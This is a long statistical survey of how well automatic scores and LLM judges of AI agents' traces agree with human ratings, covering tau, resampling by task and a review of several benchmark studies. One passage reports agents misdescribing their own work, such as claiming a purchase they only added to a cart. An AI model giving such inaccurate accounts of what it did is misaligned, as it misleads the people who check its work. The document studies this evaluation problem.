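Agresti's calculations show that averaging tau-b within strata can control for a third variable better than partial tau does, but the advantage can disappear with few strata. In an example where the third variable explained the whole association between the other two, partial tau was 0.18 with ten equal strata, while the average tau-b within strata was 0.002. With two equal strata, both were 0.14. Pass/fail gives only two strata, and some failed traces come much closer to success than others, so a score that follows partial progress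 will still agree with the raters among the failures. If the task has a finer measure of success, such as the share of tests passed, researchers can use it to make more strata.

Stratifying by test result discards many pairs. If five of a task's ten traces pass, 20 of the 45 pairs remain. It also removes differences in success from the comparison, although success is part of what raters mean by quality. The stratified figure shows only whether the score adds anything to the test result, so it should appear beside the ordinary within-task figure and not replace it.

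### How many traces and how many tasks

A worthless score can get a respectable tau by luck. If score and ratings are unrelated and neither has ties, the variance of tau over n independent traces is

variance = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)).

If a trace score is unrelated to human ratings, Kendall's tau between them has a standard deviation of 0.13 for 30 traces, 0.07 for 100 and 0.04 for 300. With 30 traces, about one in 20 such scores will have a tau outside the range from −0.25 to 0.25.

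Kendall's tau is noisier when computed within tasks than when pooled across them. For a single task with three traces, its standard deviation is 0.64. Averaging over ten such tasks reduces this to 0.64 / √10 = 0.20, compared with 0.13 for pooling the same 30 traces. The extra precision is probably part of the appeal of pooling, but it comes from pairs of traces from different tasks, which best-of-n selection never compares.

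More traces per task reduce this noise, but if the total number of traces is fixed, they also mean fewer tasks. That matters because a score may work much better on some tasks than on others. The table shows four ways to divide 300 traces among tasks. The values in the last column are based on the assumption that the true tau varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2. They are approximate because the formula strictly applies only when the true tau is zero.

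| Tasks | Traces per task | Standard deviation, worthless score | Standard deviation, if tau varies by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.041 | 0.075 |

Around 50 tasks with six traces each looks best under these assumptions. At 35 minutes per trace, one person would need 175 hours to rate all 300 traces.

If tasks have different numbers of traces, a plain average of their taus gives the noisiest estimates as much weight as the others. Taylor (1987), in *Kendall's and Spearman's Correlation Coefficients in the Presence of a Blocking Variable*, simulated two groups, of 10 and 40 items, with a true correlation of 0.4. A test that weighted the two taus equally detected the association in 49% of samples. Weighting each tau by the inverse of its variance raised this to 76%.

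Ties change the calculation too. Taylor also grouped the values into four levels, which is close to how people rate traces. In samples of ten with a true correlation of 0.6, the formula above detected the correlation in 22% of samples, while a version that allows for ties detected it in 38%.

Pass/fail references waste even more data because they produce many ties. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) found that success labels left about 75% of comparisons between agents' traces tied across a range of benchmarks, while a measure that also considers progress along the way left about 35% tied. The number of untied pairs is therefore a better guide to the size of a study than the number of traces.

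### Resampling whole tasks

The variance formula assumes independent traces, but attempts at the same task aren't independent because they share instructions, difficulty and often a rater. If a judge scores a task against the wrong requirements, it may put every pair of attempts in the wrong order.

The size of this effect varies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it on question-answering tests where several questions share a passage or are translations of one another. Allowing for these clusters raised the standard error of a model's average by 10% on one test, 88% on another and 205% on a third. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having about a ninth as many independent questions. These figures are for average accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to tau.

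The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which treats the task as the unit:

1. Draw as many tasks as the study has, at random and with replacement, keeping all the traces of each task together.
2. Compute the average within-task tau for this new set. A task drawn twice counts twice.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

Suppose there are ten tasks with three traces each, and tau is 1 for four tasks, 1/3 for three, −1/3 for two and −1 for one. The average is 0.33, so the score orders two thirds of the pairs correctly. The bootstrap interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes zero, so the score may be no better than chance.

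With so few tasks, even this interval may be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard clustered intervals fail in small samples and favours a Bayesian model that represents the clusters directly.

Resampling only tasks leaves out uncertainty about new agents. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, split the systems and documents of three summarization datasets in half. They computed a 95% interval for a metric's correlation on one half and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other. For correlations among summaries of the same document, it did only 62–73% of the time when they resampled documents alone, and 88–93% when they resampled both documents and systems. Researchers who want to claim that their trace score will work for the next agent should therefore resample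 agents too, which requires several agents that all attempted the same tasks.

Properly computed confidence intervals can be very wide, especially for rankings of systems. On a dataset with 16 systems, the interval for ROUGE-2, a standard summarization metric, ran from a tau of −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric might order anywhere from fewer than half to nearly all pairs of systems correctly.

### Testing two scores on the same traces

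Overlapping confidence intervals don't mean that two scores are equally good. If both scores find the same tasks hard to order, their errors partly cancel when one subtracts one tau from the other. Miller's formula for the standard error of a difference between two averages applies here:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂)

Suppose two scores each have an average within-task tau with a standard error of 0.06, and their taus have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.06, but ignoring the correlation would give 0.085. A lead of 0.13 is significant at the 5% level with the correct standard error, but not with the larger one.

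A permutation test does the same job without assuming a normal distribution. It starts with the difference between the two scores' taus on each task. In each of several thousand rounds, a coin toss for each task decides whether that difference changes sign. Related traces stay together because each flip applies to a whole task. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

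Deutsch, Dror and Roth recommend a permutation test that swaps the two metrics' scores for individual outputs. To test it, they made a deliberately worse version of ROUGE-1 that scored only a random part of each summary. Their permutation test detected the difference more often than a bootstrap test did, while Williams' test, which is common in translation research, almost never detected it. Swapping individual scores requires putting both metrics on a common scale first, and it ignores any remaining dependence between traces of the same task, so swapping all of a task's scores together seems safer for within-task tau.

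A study that compares many scores also needs to correct for the number of comparisons. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction to every pair of models, including those a user might prefer not to report.

### Tuning data, new agents and narrow ranges

If a developer tries many variants of a score on the test traces, some will do well by chance. Suppose the developer writes 20 judge prompts, all worthless, and tests them on ten tasks with three traces each. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will have an average within-task tau of about 0.38. Prompts run on the same model share many errors, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above zero.

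Fitting even one number on the test data can change how metrics rank. Tie calibration, described earlier, fits a threshold for each metric this way. Perrella and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to GEMBA-MQM's scores, which take only a few distinct values. The noise can't make the metric a better judge, but on test data with no human ties, calibration would have ranked the noisy version second and the original second to last. Using a separate calibration set didn't fully solve this, because the ranking then changed with the share of ties in that set.

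Researchers should choose prompts, weights and thresholds on one set of tasks and compute the final correlation on another. Splitting by trace isn't enough, since attempts at the same task would end up in both sets. If the score is meant for agents that don't exist yet, some agents should appear only in the test set.

The range of quality in the sample matters too. When all the traces are good, the differences between them are small compared with the errors of the score. If the ratings have u times their usual spread and the score's errors stay the same size, a Pearson correlation of r becomes

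u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²).

With half the usual spread, a Pearson correlation of 0.57 falls to 0.33, and the equivalent tau falls from 0.39 to 0.21, even though the score itself has not changed. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) computed correlations for groups of systems that people had ranked close together. In groups of four, Pearson's r for most metrics swung between positive and negative, though it would vary widely in such small groups anyway. In groups of eight, r was fairly stable.

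Choosing traces with an unusually wide range can also make a score look better. Deutsch, Dror and Roth found higher correlations on a dataset of summaries deliberately picked to include both high and low automatic scores than on one of randomly chosen summaries. Best-of-n selection chooses among whatever attempts one agent produces, so the test traces should be an ordinary sample of those attempts.

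A correlation with human ratings applies only to the version of the score that was tested. Gao and colleagues treated each combination of three OpenAI models, three grading scales and two sampling methods as a separate metric, giving 18 in total, and this is the right approach for trace scores too. A provider can update the model behind a judge even when the prompt stays the same. Rerunning the judge on a saved set of human-rated traces after every update would show whether the correlation still holds.

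### What to report

| A report should state | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Whether the correlation is within-task, pooled or system-level | A score that reverses every task gets a pooled tau of 0.86 |
| The formula for tau or NDCG, the tie rule and any tasks left out | One judge's accuracy is 55% or 68%, depending on the tie rule |
| The raters' agreement and what they saw | Readers can't tell a weak score from a low rater ceiling |
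| Results for length alone and success alone | On traces A to F, the pass/fail label has a tau-b of 0.80 |
| Agreement among traces with the same outcome | A noisy success detector keeps a partial tau of 0.13 |
| The numbers of tasks, agents and traces, with an interval from resampling tasks | An average tau of 0.33 over ten small tasks may be luck |
| A paired test for any claim that one score beats another | The same lead of 0.13 can look significant or not |
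| What the developers tuned, on which tasks, and how many variants they tried | The best of 20 worthless prompts can reach 0.38 |
| How the traces were chosen and how widely their ratings vary | Halving the spread of ratings cuts tau from 0.39 to 0.21 |
| The judge's model version, prompt, scale and number of samples | Readers may apply the result to what is really a different score |

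## Studies that compared trace scores with graded human ratings

Few studies have compared trace scores with graded human ratings, and even fewer have compared attempts at the same task. Nearly all tested prompted LLM judges or fixed formulas, not trained reward models. In two more studies, people rated the finished output rather than the trace.

### Doctors rating attempts at the same question

*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a sound within-task comparison. Three doctors rated clinical reasoning traces, and the study compared their grades with an automatic score separately for each question. In each short trace, a language model lists observations about the patient, cites medical evidence, reasons in two to five numbered steps and states a conclusion. It doesn't call any tools, so the traces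 are much easier to read than a coding agent's.

The score is called trajectory value. A smaller language model grades each trace on eight qualities, and a fixed formula combines the grades:

S⁺ = 0.30 coherence + 0.20 evidence + 0.20 step score + 0.10 completeness + 0.10 traceability + 0.10 answer match

S⁻ = 0.60 hallucination + 0.40 invalid steps

value = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (S⁺ − S⁻)))

Traceability is whether the conclusion follows from the steps, and answer match is whether the conclusion agrees with the reference answer. The researchers set the weights by judgment instead of learning them from ratings. The last line maps the difference between credit (S⁺) and penalty (S⁻) to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the traces. A trace with S⁺ = 0.8 and S⁻ = 0.1 gets 0.999, and one with equal credit and penalty gets 0.5.

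The doctors were geriatricians with more than five years of experience. They rated traces for 100 questions about how severely ill an elderly patient was. Each question had three traces, one with a high value, one with a medium value and one with a low value. Without seeing the values, each doctor graded all 300 traces from 1 to 5 on evidence, traceability, hallucination and overall professionalism.

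For Doctors 1 and 3, the average within-question tau was between 0.28 and 0.46 on every quality except hallucination, and Spearman's rho was between 0.30 and 0.49. All of these correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Without ties, a tau in this range would mean that the score ordered 64–73% of pairs correctly. The text gives no figures for Doctor 2, but says the correlations were weaker and suggests that this doctor had an unusual way of evaluating. That may be true, but the paper doesn't report how closely the three doctors agreed with each other, so a flaw in the score could equally explain the weaker correlations. Including Doctor 2 would lower the averages.

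Correlations for hallucination were lower with all three doctors, although hallucination has the largest weight in the formula. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hallucination is harder to judge because raters have to spot specific factual errors.

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a rough one can be calculated. Without ties, the average tau of a random score over 100 questions with three traces each has a standard deviation of 0.064, so a tau of 0.28 has a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.41. The score probably predicts these two doctors' ratings better than chance, but it's unclear by how much.

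The paper also reports that the score and the doctor put the traces in the same order on 57–83% of questions. This can't mean strict agreement on all three traces. If tau were 1 on 83% of questions, the average would be at least 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66 even if it were −1 on the rest, but the reported maximum is 0.46. Perhaps the doctors often gave traces equal grades, and the match rate counted these ties as agreement while tau did not.

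Choosing one high, one medium and one low trace also makes the task easier than best-of-n selection. Most traces in this project had very similar values, and 82% of the 87,000 that the researchers generated fell into a cluster with an average value of 0.999. Tau would probably be lower among ordinary attempts, where the differences are smaller.

One published case concerns a 95-year-old man with chest pain. The three traces scored 0.998, 0.481 and 0.142, and doctors gave them average grades of 3.67, 2.67 and 3.33. The trace with the highest score also had the highest grade, but the other two were in the wrong order, for a tau of 0.33.

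On the same set of medical questions, Zhu and colleagues also tried keeping the highest-value trace out of five. Correctness, as graded by a language model, rose only from 39.0% to 39.6%, and the hallucination ratio got slightly worse, from 0.189 to 0.208. These traces came from a different model than the ones the doctors had rated, so this is not a direct test. Still, a positive within-question tau didn't guarantee a useful gain from selection.

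### People ranking computer-use traces

*C-World* (2026), which builds practice environments for computer-use agents, compared three LLM judges with people on traces that averaged 28.5 turns. People independently ranked anonymized traces for 40 queries. This seems to be a within-task comparison too, and it is the only one here that reports human agreement on the same scale as the judges' results.

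| Compared with human rankings | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| Another person | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.759 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4o | 0.688 |

The paper calls 0.773 the human ceiling and concludes that the remaining disagreement reflects the subjectivity of the task, not unreliable judges. But 0.773 is the agreement between two people, and the rater ceiling is higher. The attenuation formula, which is only approximate for Spearman's rho, puts it at √0.773 = 0.88. Dividing the judges' correlations by 0.88 gives estimated true correlations of 0.86 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The best judge is about as good as a second person at this task, but it still makes some errors of its own.

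The researchers presumably anonymized the traces because different agents produced them. If so, the scores may correlate with the ratings partly because they separate strong agents from weak ones, which doesn't help with best-of-n selection.

### Thirty web traces

*AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled traces from different web-browsing tasks. Its LLM judge grades five properties separately, using written criteria. Student volunteers graded 30 traces using the same criteria and the same record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The intervals in the table are not from the paper.

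| Property | Pearson's r | 95% interval for r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task decomposition | 0.78 | 0.58 to 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Observation reading | 0.62 | 0.33 to 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Self-verification | 0.56 | 0.25 to 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Objective quality | 0.54 | 0.22 to 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Backtracking and exploration | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
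| Overall, as reported | 0.57 | | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The overall figure is the average of five correlations, so it doesn't describe any single trace score. One of the five scores, objective quality, measures how clear and specific the user's goal is, so a badly behaved agent given a clear goal would score well on it.

To see how uncertain a correlation of 0.57 from 30 traces is, we can use Fisher's transformation, which makes the sampling error of r roughly normal:

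z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

Here z is 0.648 and its standard error is 0.192. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.27 to 1.02, which corresponds to correlations of 0.26 to 0.77. A single correlation of 0.57 on 30 traces is therefore compatible with a weak score or a very good one. Averaging five correlations narrows the interval, but probably not by much, since all five come from the same traces.

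The reported tau of 0.56 is also surprisingly high, since the bell-curve conversion turns a Pearson correlation of 0.57 into a tau of only 0.39. Coarse grades probably explain the gap. When both sets of scores have only two levels, Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and tau-b are equal, and with a few levels they stay close. If the paper used tau-b, as most statistical software does, 0.56 doesn't mean that the judge ordered 78% of all pairs correctly, because many pairs may be tied.

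Ou and colleagues don't report how closely the volunteers agreed with each other. If their disagreement limited the highest possible correlation to 0.79, as in Rosset and colleagues' study of web-browsing traces, the average correlation of 0.57 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.72.

They also used the judge to filter training data, keeping the 6,000 highest-scoring of 46,000 web-browsing samples, and fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on them. It completed 8.7% of the tasks in WebArena, a test of web agents, compared with 7.8% for the same model trained on all the samples. The paper gives the exact gain as 0.98 percentage points, which would be eight more successes on the full set of 812 tasks and could easily be luck.

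The filtered data did at least as well with 13% of the samples, which saves a lot of training. But the experiment had no comparison with 6,000 randomly chosen samples, so it isn't clear that the judge's scores had anything to do with the result.

### Separate judges for plans, tools and efficiency

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, collected grades for many more traces. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. The framework has five metrics:

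- Goal fulfillment is whether the final result meets the user's goal.
- Logical consistency is whether each step follows from what came before.
- Execution efficiency is whether the agent avoided wasted steps.
- Plan quality is whether the plan suited the goal.
- Plan adherence is whether the agent followed its plan.

Two more judges check whether the agent chose the right tools and called them correctly. All the judges are prompts for Claude Sonnet 4, which gives a grade from 0 to 3.

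The 117 traces come from an agent that answers hard research questions by searching the web. One person graded each trace on each metric, and another checked the grades. The researchers used half the traces to develop the prompts and the other half to test them. The table comparing scores with human grades covers the two tool judges and four of the five metrics, leaving out goal fulfillment.

| Judge | Correlation, 58 development traces | Correlation, 59 test traces | Same grade as the person, test traces |
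|---|---|---|---|
| Plan adherence | 0.87 | 0.92 | 86% |
| Tool selection | 0.66 | 0.90 | 87% |
| Logical consistency | 0.63 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Tool calling | 0.59 | 0.71 | 73% |
| Plan quality | 0.57 | 0.67 | 70% |
| Execution efficiency | 0.51 | 0.62 | 36% |

The last column merges the two middle grades, leaving three levels. On the test traces, the 95% interval is about 0.86 to 0.95 for plan adherence and 0.44 to 0.76 for execution efficiency, so some of the differences between judges are real.

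The execution efficiency judge gave the same grade as the person on only 36% of traces, but its grades had a correlation of 0.62 with the person's. Jia and colleagues think it sometimes graded traces too low because of errors unrelated to efficiency. A constant shift in grades does not change a correlation, so the judge may be usable for ranking traces but not for deciding whether a trace meets a fixed standard.

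All six correlations were higher on the test traces than on the development traces, so overfitting of the prompts doesn't explain the good results. For tool selection, the increase from 0.66 to 0.90 looks too large to be chance alone. The test traces contained 73 serious tool-selection errors, compared with 48 in the development traces, and a wider range of quality raises a correlation even if the judge is no better.

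The paper's main result measures error detection. Together, the judges found 267 of the 281 errors (95%) that experts had marked in the test traces, while the single judge that came with the dataset found 55%. But a judge can detect errors well and still disagree with human grades. The execution efficiency judge found 93% of the errors in its area, yet its grade usually differed from the human grader's.

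Some of the disagreement comes from randomness in the judges. Jia and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same traces, and Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.93 for execution efficiency but only 0.63 for plan quality. The Spearman–Brown formula applies to repeated runs as well as to multiple raters. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one run, averaging five runs would raise the reliability for plan quality from 0.63 to 0.89. The correlation for plan quality could then rise from 0.67 to about 0.80, assuming the reported 0.67 comes from single runs.

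A revised version of *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* reports that three people graded the 117 traces. The average alpha between judges and people was 0.73 on the development traces and 0.67 on the test traces. The paper gives 0.70 and 0.67 for agreement among the people, but calls these figures an "agreement rate". If they are also alphas, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. If they are percentages of identical grades, they can't be compared with the judges' alphas.

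Jia and colleagues also tested two judges on 17 traces from a commercial data-analysis agent. Scores for logical consistency had a correlation of 0.80 with human grades, and scores for execution efficiency had a correlation of 0.77. Because there were so few traces, the confidence interval for the 0.80 correlation is wide, from about 0.51 to 0.92.

All of these correlations pool traces from different questions, so they don't show how well the judges would rank attempts at one question.

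### A trained reward model for robots

Only one of these studies, from robotics, used a learned score. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes video and text as input, to grade a robot's attempt at a task from 1 to 5. The trace is a video of the attempt. The training labels came from a larger model, GPT-5-mini, not from people.

In about 20% of the training pairs, GPT-5-mini contradicted itself by giving video A a higher grade than video B but preferring B in a direct comparison. The researchers trusted the comparisons and changed the grades as little as possible to fit them. Suppose four videos have grades of 2, 1, 5 and 3, and the comparisons rank them, from worst to best, as the second, fourth, first and third. In that order, the grades are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two are out of order, so the method replaces both with their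 average, 2.5, rounded up to 3. The corrected grades are 1, 3, 3 and 5.

The researchers then tested the trained model on 1,000 random test items with detailed human ratings. They compared it with RoboReward, an earlier reward model of the same size.

| Output | New model, Spearman's rho | RoboReward, Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| Single grades | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.55 | 0.49 |

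If each figure is based on all 1,000 items, the 95% intervals are about 0.37 to 0.47 for 0.42 and 0.33 to 0.43 for 0.38. The intervals would be wider if the items were split between the two formats. The improvement in single grades could therefore be chance, although a paired test on the same items might show whether it is.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues conclude that pairwise judgments match human preferences better than single grades do. The two rows don't establish this, because they measure different things. Single grades cover items from many tasks, while the two items in each pair share a task or a video. A pairwise choice can also only be a win, loss or tie. A fair comparison would turn the single grades into choices on the same pairs.

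The test set also mixes robot videos with answers to questions about videos, so 0.42 doesn't measure the grading of traces alone. On the robot attempts in the full test set, the new model's grades were off by an average of 0.96 points on the five-point scale. The paper doesn't report how closely the raters agreed with each other on the 1,000 items, so the highest agreement a model could be expected to reach is unknown.

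Even so, the new reward model seems to have been more useful in practice. The researchers used each model to guide a system that generates videos of robots carrying out instructions. In 68 paired comparisons, at least two of three people preferred the new model's result about 69% of the time.

### Ratings of the output alone

Two other studies report agreement between LLM judges and people, and both could be mistaken for evidence about traces. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how a chatbot's answers change when the user gives it a role, such as cardiologist. Their LLM judge answers a checklist of yes/no questions about each reply and converts the share of passes into a score from 1 to 5. Three people applied the same checklists to 100 pairs of replies, producing 566 scores. The Spearman correlations between the judge's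 scores and each person's were 0.77, 0.70 and 0.76.

These ratings are of replies from chatbots that did not use tools. Two of the eight qualities cover a whole conversation, which is a little closer to a trace. The judge's scores matched human ratings less closely on those two, with correlations of 0.60–0.63 for task consistency and 0.36–0.69 for style consistency, compared with 0.84–0.89 for depth of expert content.

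The shared checklist also makes agreement easier. A language model wrote the questions, and raters who only answer them can't penalise a reply for faults the checklist leaves out. The correlations therefore show that the judge applies a checklist much as people do, but not that it shares their view of quality.

Ji and colleagues also show why a high correlation with human ratings may not be enough to compare systems. When the true difference between two systems is small, a judge's biases can decide which one looks better. For correctness of domain knowledge, the judge's correlations with human ratings were 0.78–0.84. The researchers then had four different judges score the same 200 pairs of replies. Two judges scored correctness higher when the chatbot was given a role, by 0.08 and 0.02 points, and the other two scored it lower, by 0.07 and 0.15 points.

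*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) uses traces only to build test tasks. The researchers took records of real people working with coding agents and reconstructed the files and software each person had started with. New agents then did the same work. People and LLM judges rated the resulting files, not how the agents had produced them.

Two people independently graded 56 of these results from 0 to 2 on each of 11 qualities. A third person read their grades and reasons, then set a reference grade. The table shows Cohen's kappa, averaged over the qualities with weights that experts chose.

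| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Person with person | 0.341 |
| Judge with person | 0.144 |
| Person with reference grade | 0.542 |
| Judge with reference grade | 0.173 |

The comparison with the reference grades favours the people, because the third person had seen their work. In the direct comparison, which is fairer, the judge agreed with people less than half as well as people agreed with each other. The researchers had also repeatedly revised the judge's instructions to make it match the reference grades, apparently using the same 56 results, so agreement on new results could be even lower.

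Shi and colleagues present the judge as a partial substitute for human graders because it agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether a result was at least partly usable, while the two human graders averaged 92.9%. But if nearly all the results are usable, a judge that rates every result usable will score about as high. On robustness, the judge's kappa was exactly 0, the value a judge gets when it gives every item the same grade.

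The results vary widely between qualities, though. On software architecture, the judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.306 against 0.317). On whether the code ran properly, it agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other (0.283 against 0.622).

### The results on one scale

Spearman's rho is the easiest scale for comparing these studies, since most of them report it and Pearson's r is usually close to it. Kappa doesn't convert to a correlation, so the last row can't be compared directly with the others.

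| Study | What people rated | Learned score? | Grouping | Correlation with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 300 short medical traces | No | Within question | 0.30–0.49, two of three doctors | No figure |
| *C-World* | Computer-use traces for 40 queries | No | Apparently within query | 0.69–0.76 | 0.77 |
| Ou and colleagues | 30 web traces | No | Pooled | 0.43–0.86, average 0.62 | No figure |
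| Jia and colleagues | 59 research traces | No | Pooled | 0.62–0.92, type not named | Unclear |
| Wang, Zhan and colleagues | Robot videos and answers about videos | Yes | Pooled | 0.42 | No figure |
| Ji and colleagues | Chat replies | No | Pooled | 0.70–0.77 | Kappa of 0.62 on checklist items |
| Shi and colleagues | 56 finished pieces of work | No | Pooled | Kappa of 0.14 | Kappa of 0.34 |

By the bell-curve conversion, a rho of 0.42 puts about 64% of pairs in the right order, and a rho of 0.76 puts about 78% in the right order. The conversion is rough when grades are coarse, as with the web traces. The learned score has one of the lowest correlations, but this is weak evidence about learned scores in general, because grading robot videos is a different problem from reading an agent's messages and tool calls. No study here tested a trained reward model and an LLM judge on the same language-agent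 traces.

The medical study has lower correlations than the pooled trace studies, as expected if differences between tasks inflate pooled figures. *C-World* is an exception, perhaps because its traces came from agents of different strength. The studies also differ in their raters, tasks and judges, so it's unclear from the table how much of the gap comes from grouping.

None of these studies reports NDCG. Only the medical and web studies report tau, and neither tested a learned score. A brief literature search for tau found no study that uses both metrics to compare a learned score with graded human ratings of language-agent traces. The search did not cover NDCG separately, so such a study may exist.

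Reporting both tau and NDCG would take little extra work once people have graded the traces. For the 95-year-old patient, tau is 0.33 because the score reversed the order of the two lower-rated traces. With the doctors' average grades as gains, NDCG is 0.99, or 0.64 after correcting for chance, because the highest-rated trace came first.

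## Studies that used success labels, preferences or other judges instead

Most researchers check trace scores against yes/no labels from experts, preferences from language models, test results or the scores of other judges, all of which are cheaper than graded human ratings.

These substitutes are much cheaper than having people read traces, and they work on a much larger scale. In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model score every turn of more than 16,000 runs, which added only about 21% to the text that the agents themselves had to process. The formula that Sahoo and colleagues use for coding traces needs no language model and ran on an 11-core computer. Where a reliable checker exists, it's also more objective than a reader. A test suite gives the same result every time, whatever the agent says about its work.

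### Experts who label success

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 traces from four web-browsing agents. Experts answered three yes/no questions about each trace: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it kept repeating actions without making progress. The researchers compared the experts' success labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and of the rule-based checks that come with the tasks.

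The main measure is precision, the share of traces marked as successes that really were successes. It suits filtering training data, where every false success becomes a bad example. The best judge, GPT-4o with a text version of the final web page, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the traces it accepted were failures.

The rule-based checks had higher precision, 83.8%, but missed 44% of the real successes. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

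But precision doesn't measure how well a score orders traces. The next table covers the 310 test traces from WebArena, one of the five task collections. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based check |
|---|---|---|
| Traces marked as successes | 151 | 81 |
| Of these, real successes | 106 | 64 |
| Precision | 70% | 79% |
| Share of the 119 real successes found | 89% | 54% |
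| Share of the 191 failures rejected | 76% | 91% |
| Pairwise accuracy, ties counted as half correct | 83% | 72% |

The last row is the average of the two rows above it. The rules are better at selecting clean training data, but the judge is better at identifying the success when given one success and one failure. These pairs were drawn from all tasks pooled together, so the figures may differ when both attempts are at the same task.

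Both methods also ranked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL in the wrong order. Experts counted 33 successes for GPT-4o and 26 for Qwen2.5-VL on these tasks, while the rules gave 20 and 23 and the judge gave 39 and 41.

Rules this strict are a poor reference for testing judges. Lù and colleagues mention an earlier team that reported 80.6% accuracy for its judge against WebArena's own rules. Such a test counts a judge as wrong for accepting the sentence about Acadia.

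The judges erred in a different way, by believing the agent too readily. In one task, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, the agent opened the wrong product page but described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description.

The other two questions are closer to what people mean by quality. A judge running on the small model GPT-4o mini did badly on both, though larger models may do better. Its precision for side effects was about 7%. The published figures are consistent with 72 of the 1,106 test traces (6.5%) having side effects, so a flagged trace was hardly more likely to have them than one picked at random. For repetition, the judge's precision was 78–93%, but it missed 41–83% of cases, depending on what it was shown of the page.

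Expert labels have errors too. A second annotator relabelled GPT-4o's traces on WebArena and agreed on success in 89.3% of cases, which gives a kappa of 0.78 if both annotators passed about 42% of the traces. The agreement is good, but it covers one agent on one collection, and Rosset and colleagues' expert later disputed some of these annotators' labels.

*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) took a similar approach to agents that operate a desktop computer. Scripts had already checked the final state of each task, but the team didn't consider them reliable enough, so it had people label all 272 traces. An agent counted as successful only if it reached the requested state without causing changes that someone would have to undo.

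The best method in the study combines several models and prompts and requires a unanimous vote. Of the traces it marked as successes, 89.8% were successes (its precision), and 93.3% of those it marked as failures were failures. These figures depend on the mix of traces, which was about half successes and half failures. If the method gave a verdict on every trace, it found about 94% of the successes and wrongly accepted about 11% of the failures. With those error rates, its precision would fall to 48% for an agent that succeeds one time in ten. If it withheld a verdict whenever the vote was split, the published figures cover only the clearer cases.

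In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge a single turn. They search real traces for moments when an agent did something undesirable, such as retrying a failed command unchanged. They cut the trace just before that moment and have another model write the next turn. Three language models grade the new turn from 0 to 5, and it passes if the average grade is at least 4.

Two human annotators independently assessed each of 100 sampled cases without seeing the panel's scores or the name of the model. The panel's pass/fail verdict matched theirs 81.0% of the time, about as often as the annotators matched each other. On average, 26.7% of turns passed, so two graders passing turns at random at that rate would agree on 61% of them. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.5.

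This check tests only the cutoff at 4, so the panel could put all the turns below 4 in the wrong order without changing the result. Two of the panel's three models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the nine models tested, so they graded some of their own turns.

Success labels can therefore show that a score detects success as people see it, which a script cannot show. They do not show whether the score can distinguish a good success from a poor one.

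### Preference pairs chosen by language models

Preferences can capture differences in quality between two successful traces. Plan-RewardBench, by Wang and colleagues, contains 1,171 pairs of traces, and language models chose the better trace in each pair.

The researchers ran agents built on several models. Unaltered runs make up 70% of the traces, and the rest contain planted errors, such as a dropped constraint or a failed call repeated without changes. Three judges graded each trace from 1 to 5, and the median became its score. If the grades differed by two points or more, or the judges disagreed about a critical fault, the trace was reviewed again, and the researchers discarded cases that stayed unclear. They then paired high-scoring traces with lower-scoring ones and kept a pair only if a separate judge that saw both traces also preferred the higher-scoring one.

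This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the pairs that are ambiguous to language models, which a developer choosing among real attempts would also have to deal with.

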